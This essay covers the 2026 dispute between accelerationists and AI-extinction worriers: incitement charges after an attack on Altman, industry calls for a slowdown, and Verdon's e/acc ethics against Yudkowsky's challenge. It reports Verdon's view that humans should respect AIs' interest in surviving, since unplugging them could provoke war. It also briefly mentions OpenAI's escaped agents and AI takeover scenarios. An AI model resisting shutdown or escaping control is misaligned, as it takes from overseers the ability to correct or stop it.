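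Accelerationists revived the charge within days. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote that doomers should look at "what they have helped incite". Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026) quotes him as also calling the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Andreessen seems to have gone further. *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), from the podcast newsletter The AI Daily Brief, paraphrases him as holding that people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for violence by their followers, but it does not give his exact words.

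If the authorities' account is right, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive. About two years earlier, the accused man had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of his 34 or so messages there explicitly called for violence, though one was ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack.

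But people have turned violent over AI without any apparent fear of extinction. Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center, and the councilman found a note reading "No data centers". In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) attributes public hostility to job losses, environmental damage and psychological harm as well as to talk of extinction, and points out that AI companies have themselves warned for years that their products could be catastrophic. If such warnings are incitement, Altman is guilty of it too, since he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

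Andreessen's "anything" is wrong about most believers, since many people now think AI may destroy humanity and almost none of them have attacked anybody, though it may be true of a very small number. Yudkowsky answers that violence would be useless even to someone desperate enough to try it. A company that lost an executive would appoint another, and if one company failed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares the attacker to someone who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the diagnosis is. He adds that violence harms his cause, and accuses some accelerationists of goading his side into it for that reason.

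An accelerationist who posts as XLR8Harder objected that thinking violence ineffective is different from not wanting it. The objection has some force, because arguing that violence is useless won't restrain people who have convinced themselves that one killing would help. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* made a related point about the puppies: they don't cause cancer, whereas the attacker presumably saw Altman as a cause of the danger. Yudkowsky does write that Altman should have no fear of "fire in the night". He says he relies on the practical argument because some readers would find an appeal to his side's good morals unconvincing.

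### "e/acc vs. decel"

Accelerationists often presented the dispute as a choice between e/acc and decel, and journalists picked up a similar division. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described a land of accelerationists and doomers.

The label "decel" implies something about a person's motives as well as their view on speed. In the March 2023 conversation, Verdon argued that fast progress requires variety, with many companies and models competing, and that variety makes a system hard to control. He reasoned that people who want control must therefore slow things down, and concluded that the two were "the same goal". That doesn't follow, because a person can want to slow one technology for fear of what it will do without wanting to run anything.

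The term "doomer" is just as broad. In his essay, Andreessen applies it to people who expect extinction, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who think automation destroys jobs. These groups often disagree with one another about what matters.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, answered that Yudkowsky and most people worried about AI favor nuclear power and nearly all other technology. Yudkowsky's own politics support this and make "decel" a misleading label, since he opposes one technology rather than technology in general. He describes himself as an old-school, Heinlein-style libertarian. If a product endangers only customers who know and accept the risk, he would generally leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, he would let cities or countries set their own rules. He wants a treaty only for products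 that can kill people on the other side of the planet, such as superintelligence.

Most of the public fits neither label. In a March 2026 NBC News poll that Nolan cites, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Much of the opposition to data centers is about electricity bills and water.

### The politics of 2026

The division became harder to maintain when the people building AI began to ask for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. He opposes a general pause.

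David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Andreessen had used the same phrase in 2023 for what bootleggers want. The suspicion is fair because Amodei's company, Anthropic, would help shape rules that its rivals had to follow. But Amodei aims the rules at the leading laboratories, so they would apply first to Anthropic and its largest competitors. Small start-ups would be exempt unless legislators set the threshold too low.

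Political spending fits Andreessen's theory badly. Leading the Future, the super PAC that his firm helped launch, opposes many AI regulations and the candidates who support them. Wright reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave it $50 million. The bootlegger theory predicts that the president of a leading AI company would fund the push for regulation, but Brockman funded the opposition alongside Andreessen's firm. Searches found no reliable figure for the firm's own contribution.

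Trump's position also shifted. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that by early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

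Searches found no comment by Andreessen or Yudkowsky on Amodei's November plan or on the task force. Yudkowsky had already written in the spring that the industry selects founders who are blind to the difficulties, and that if Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. In September, Yudkowsky and colleagues complained that OpenAI had come only "kinda-sorta clean" about its escaped agents, and not until the end of July. Yudkowsky wants a law that stops all of these companies at once, while Amodei wants one that lets them continue more slowly.

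## Whether human survival matters: Yudkowsky and Verdon

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, but both want people to survive. Yudkowsky came to suspect that Verdon, by contrast, would not mind if AI replaced humanity. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on Verdon's values, which he has described differently to different audiences.

### From thermodynamics to ethics

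The main source for e/acc's philosophy is the set of notes that Beff Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022. The notes start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of the energy and give it off as heat. England proposed that this helps explain how life began.

Verdon and bayeslord extend the idea to everything that grows. They argue that cells, brains, companies and economies all survive by capturing free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Whatever captures more of it grows and outlasts its rivals. Finding free energy takes intelligence, so over time selection should favor larger and smarter civilizations. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence and see the techno-capital machine as continuing a process that began with the first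 cells.

These claims are descriptive, and some are speculative. Verdon and bayeslord then turn them into advice, telling people to follow the "will of the universe" by helping such civilizations along. Physics doesn't support that step. One critic imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the same objection, that a thing isn't good just because it is natural, along with the accelerationists' reply that fighting the universe is pointless. But the trend doesn't need a movement to promote it if nobody can resist it, and if people can, they still need a reason not to.

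The notes also introduce value earlier, in their opening point, where Verdon and bayeslord write that matter rearranges itself to extract "energy and utility" from its surroundings. Utility, unlike energy, isn't a physical quantity, so the premise already contains part of the conclusion.

The appeal of the idea may be more personal. In the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, Verdon said the idea had pulled him out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole", in which nothing had a point because the universe would end in heat death.

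### Bodies and zombies

The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon calls himself a posthumanist, because he thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord compare a human-centered view of intelligence to the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. The comparison doesn't work, because that belief was a factual error and a person can want humanity to survive without making one.

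If intelligence stops being biological, the new minds might feel nothing. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves intelligently but has no experiences. Verdon and bayeslord say there is "no need to worry" about zombies, because they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds.

This is a factual claim, and much of e/acc's optimism depends on it. The best argument for it is that evolution presumably made animals conscious because consciousness helped them. But a machine may not need experience to do what brains use it for, and neither side has much evidence. Even if conscious minds do win, they could be miserable or indifferent to everyone else. And if minds without consciousness captured more energy, a consistent follower of the "will of the universe" would have to favor them.

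### Yudkowsky's challenge

In late 2023, around the time Forbes revealed Verdon's identity, Yudkowsky asked him on Twitter what he would say about such a case. The LessWrong post *Unpicking Extinction* quotes the challenge at length. Yudkowsky feared a future with nobody in it to enjoy it, and made clear that he did not insist on biological humans. He predicted that a superintelligence that killed everyone and consumed nearby galaxies would not want "other happy minds around", or want to be happy itself.

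He then wrote out what he took to be Verdon's position. In this version, Verdon does not care enough about the prediction to say he disagrees with it, and adds, "I'm happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would." Using free energy turns it into waste heat, so a civilization that captures more energy makes entropy rise faster.

Yudkowsky temporarily unblocked Verdon's account in case Verdon had a substantive response, and described what one would look like. Verdon would have to predict, as an empirical fact, that AIs built on almost any design would care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves, and would take the time to experience the universe consciously and with wonder. He would also have to predict that humanity's descendants would raise every human who asked, and no one else, to equality with themselves, and would forbid slavery and worse horrors wherever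 they governed. He would have to hold that it was possible to know this about the physical world, rather than take it on faith. Finally, the prediction would have to be a crux for him, meaning that he would back off if convinced it was false.

That is a lot to ask, since Verdon could care about conscious minds and still give a weaker answer, for example that the AIs people are likely to build would treat others decently. The demand for a crux matters most, because an answer would show whether his support for acceleration depends on what it leads to. Searches found no reply from him.

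Yudkowsky also doubted that a debate would achieve much. He said that he could debate Verdon in theory, but that they did not seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes. He thought the outcome was terrible, and as far as he could tell, Verdon thought it was good. Zvi Mowshowitz read Verdon the same way.

### Whether intelligence brings kindness

The answer Yudkowsky asked for conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A reader of Mowshowitz's account offered an argument for the thesis. Even if every superintelligence were kind, an engineer could put one in a simulation and keep asking it what an AI that wanted only paperclips would do next, wiping its memory each time. If the engineer fed the answers to machines in the real world, the whole system would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill, provided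 the superintelligence never learned what its answers were for.

This argument shows only that an unkind superintelligence is possible. A critic can still think such minds would rarely arise. At least one reader did, and said they believed Yudkowsky's supposedly demanding answer, with caveats.

Verdon's emphasis on selection doesn't help his case here. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whose views *Unpicking Extinction* summarizes, argues that competition among AIs may favor selfish ones. Humans and some other animals also evolved under competition, but kinship, cooperation and moral norms restrained them, and AIs may have no such restraints. *Unpicking Extinction* adds that if the AIs then fought among themselves, they might waste the energy that e/acc wants civilization to capture.

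Yudkowsky and Soares explain their own view most fully on their book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They say they do care about other entities, including minds that run on transistors and have nothing like human values, and they think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But wanting strange minds to flourish is itself a value, which they call cosmopolitan, and they think most possible minds lack it. So, they argue, people who want a varied universe can't safely give control of it to the first superintelligence they manage to build.

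Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI burns humanity and the neighboring aliens for fuel and takes apart the stars. It uses the energy to stage galaxies full of elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The AI can't enjoy them itself, because it took itself apart long ago to make room for more shows. This AI would be a great success if judged only by the energy it captured.

Commenters under *Unpicking Extinction* disagreed about how likely such an outcome is. One suspected that Yudkowsky was still imagining an AI with one narrow goal, and thought that an AI with curiosity and a taste for varied experience might well care about others. Another replied that curiosity and a taste for variety are as narrow a target as paperclips. The reply is right that an AI wouldn't have these traits automatically. But developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which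 may make some human values more likely than they would be in a mind picked at random from all the possible ones. Yudkowsky's point that good behavior in training doesn't reveal a model's goals is a stronger objection to this than the number of possible minds.

### Whether Yudkowsky misread Verdon

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had misunderstood Verdon. One compared entropy's role in e/acc to that of money in Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, where getting rich isn't good in itself but is a strong sign that a person is on the right track. Another passed on a friend's view that e/acc is a philosophy of alignment by default, in which markets would keep AI friendly because exterminating people would be an economic loss. The friend added that Verdon had said a world with less consciousness would be worse. If that is right, Verdon and Yudkowsky disagree about facts and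 had plenty to debate.

Verdon avoided some opponents but debated others. He backed out of a debate with Hendrycks and turned down Dwarkesh Patel, even after Patel offered to stream the debate live without a moderator. Verdon accused Patel of wanting to promote cryptocurrencies. In September 2023, he debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who shares Yudkowsky's fears. On the podcast Moment of Zen, he and bayeslord debated AI safety with Nathan Labenz and others, including whether humans are now in the position of the Neanderthals before modern humans arrived.

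Verdon said more about his values in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, shortly after Yudkowsky's challenge. The debate dealt mostly with Verdon's views. Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes, found Verdon much more reasonable than he was on Twitter. Both Mowshowitz and Leahy thought the two debaters had similar pictures of how the world works. At least once, Verdon briefly conceded that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake, which contradicts the position Yudkowsky had written out for him. But Mowshowitz also complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and sweeping ones, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the concession.

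Verdon was less polite afterwards on Twitter, where he accused Leahy of calling for violence, although Leahy had only been describing how states use force to keep competition within bounds. Verdon also invited Yudkowsky to debate him. Searches found nothing closer to a reply, and no sign that the debate took place.

### Verdon in 2026

In July 2026, the podcast Manifold published a long interview with Verdon by the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. Verdon explained why his tweets are a poor guide to his beliefs. He said Twitter's algorithm pushed every argument toward two extremes, so he made Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" who took the extreme opposite the prevailing view on AI safety, whatever Verdon himself believed.

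Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to people who feel that nothing could compensate them if humans went away. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution gave people a wish for their genes to last. But he said they should step back and look at the whole system impartially. He didn't say whether anything could compensate them. Later, Hsu described e/acc's goal as harnessing ever more energy, as opposed to "ape happiness", and asked if that was fair. Verdon said, "Yeah, totally," then added that it doesn't mean leaving our brains behind.

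Verdon dismissed suffering, which he said isn't "even an objective thing" in physics. He treats pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist, and would rather measure persistence directly. But pain matters to the creature that feels it, whether or not physics can measure it. Verdon seems to agree in practice, because in the same interview he argued for spreading AI widely to save lives and avoid "unnecessary suffering".

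Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die". He argues that whatever stays the same becomes less suited to a changing world and dies out, and that whatever changes fast stops resembling what it was. He expects genetically altered humans, human-machine hybrids and AIs with no tie to humanity all to exist, and says he is at peace with all these paths. He would upload his own mind to a computer if he could. He may be right that the fastest tend to win, which is one reason Yudkowsky wants a treaty that binds every country. But if machines improve faster than people do, the people who accelerated could be left behind along with everyone else.

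Verdon says that no one can stop progress, yet he also fears that doomers will stifle it through a world government. He worries most about a single, very powerful AI controlled by one company or state. He thinks that people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, a process he calls "hyperstition", and he cites AI companies that study cyberattacks and end up with models that are good at them. He has no faith in a pause because he expects the United States and China would secretly break any deal. He used to want no central control, but he now accepts that some balance is needed and that some rules for AI may eventually make sense, though not yet.

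He argues that AI won't turn on people partly because current AIs have little or no interest in their own survival: they start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. If that changes, he thinks people who want to unplug them could provoke a war, so humans should also learn to respect the machines' interest in surviving. For the longer term, he relies on trade, which he says turns self-interest into a kind of "emergent altruism".

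This is the closest he has come to answering Yudkowsky's challenge, but it doesn't meet it, because an AI that treats people well for profit doesn't value them as ends in themselves. It would have no reason to keep treating them well once it could do everything they do more cheaply.

Near the end of the interview, Verdon said his "ultimate good" is a civilization's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying the power it uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company is trying to increase the intelligence per watt. The formula does not include whether any of that intelligence is human or happy.

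### Who would accept extinction

Most accelerationists probably don't share Verdon's detachment. Mowshowitz wrote in December 2023 that in surveys only a small minority of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, "perhaps roughly 15%", endorsed the view he attributed to Verdon, that human extinction would be acceptable. He named no pollster, sample size or question, and searches did not turn up the survey. It may have been an informal Twitter poll, so the figure supports little more than the claim that most adherents reject the view. A sympathetic essay, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, gives a better idea of what attracts them. It praises e/acc for its libertarian slant and its interest in biotechnology, mind uploading and space.

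The table's rows cover a question of fact, whether AI successors would have minds worth valuing, and its columns cover a question of value, whether their existence would make up for human extinction.

| | It would make up for extinction | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Successors would have minds worth valuing** | Verdon, probably | The typical e/acc adherent, probably |
| **They would not** | Verdon as Yudkowsky described him | Yudkowsky |

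Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wiped out humanity would leave the galaxies empty of anything worthwhile. They also think that good successors would not excuse the killing, which they call a "grotesque tragedy in its own right". Yudkowsky would be content with a future in which people chose to become something else.

Verdon belongs in the top row because he expects conscious minds to win. His column is less certain. He may believe only that conscious AIs would be better than nothing if an asteroid killed everyone, and many people who are horrified by extinction could agree with that. But he has passed up several chances to say that losing humanity would be a disaster even if AI flourished. Typical adherents are also hard to place, because many have probably never considered the question.

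Some moral philosophy supports the top left cell. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs could create vast amounts of moral value if they took over and built an advanced civilization. For a utilitarian who cares mainly about the far future, human extinction from such a takeover would then be far less bad than an asteroid impact that ended all complex life. This is awkward for effective altruists who reason this way but condemn Verdon for doing the same.

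The bottom left cell would suit only someone who values energy use or intelligence even if nobody is there to experience it. Yudkowsky was in effect asking whether Verdon would stay in the left column if he learned that the bottom row was true. If Verdon would move, he has as much reason as Yudkowsky to find out whether AIs will have minds worth valuing before anyone builds a superintelligence.
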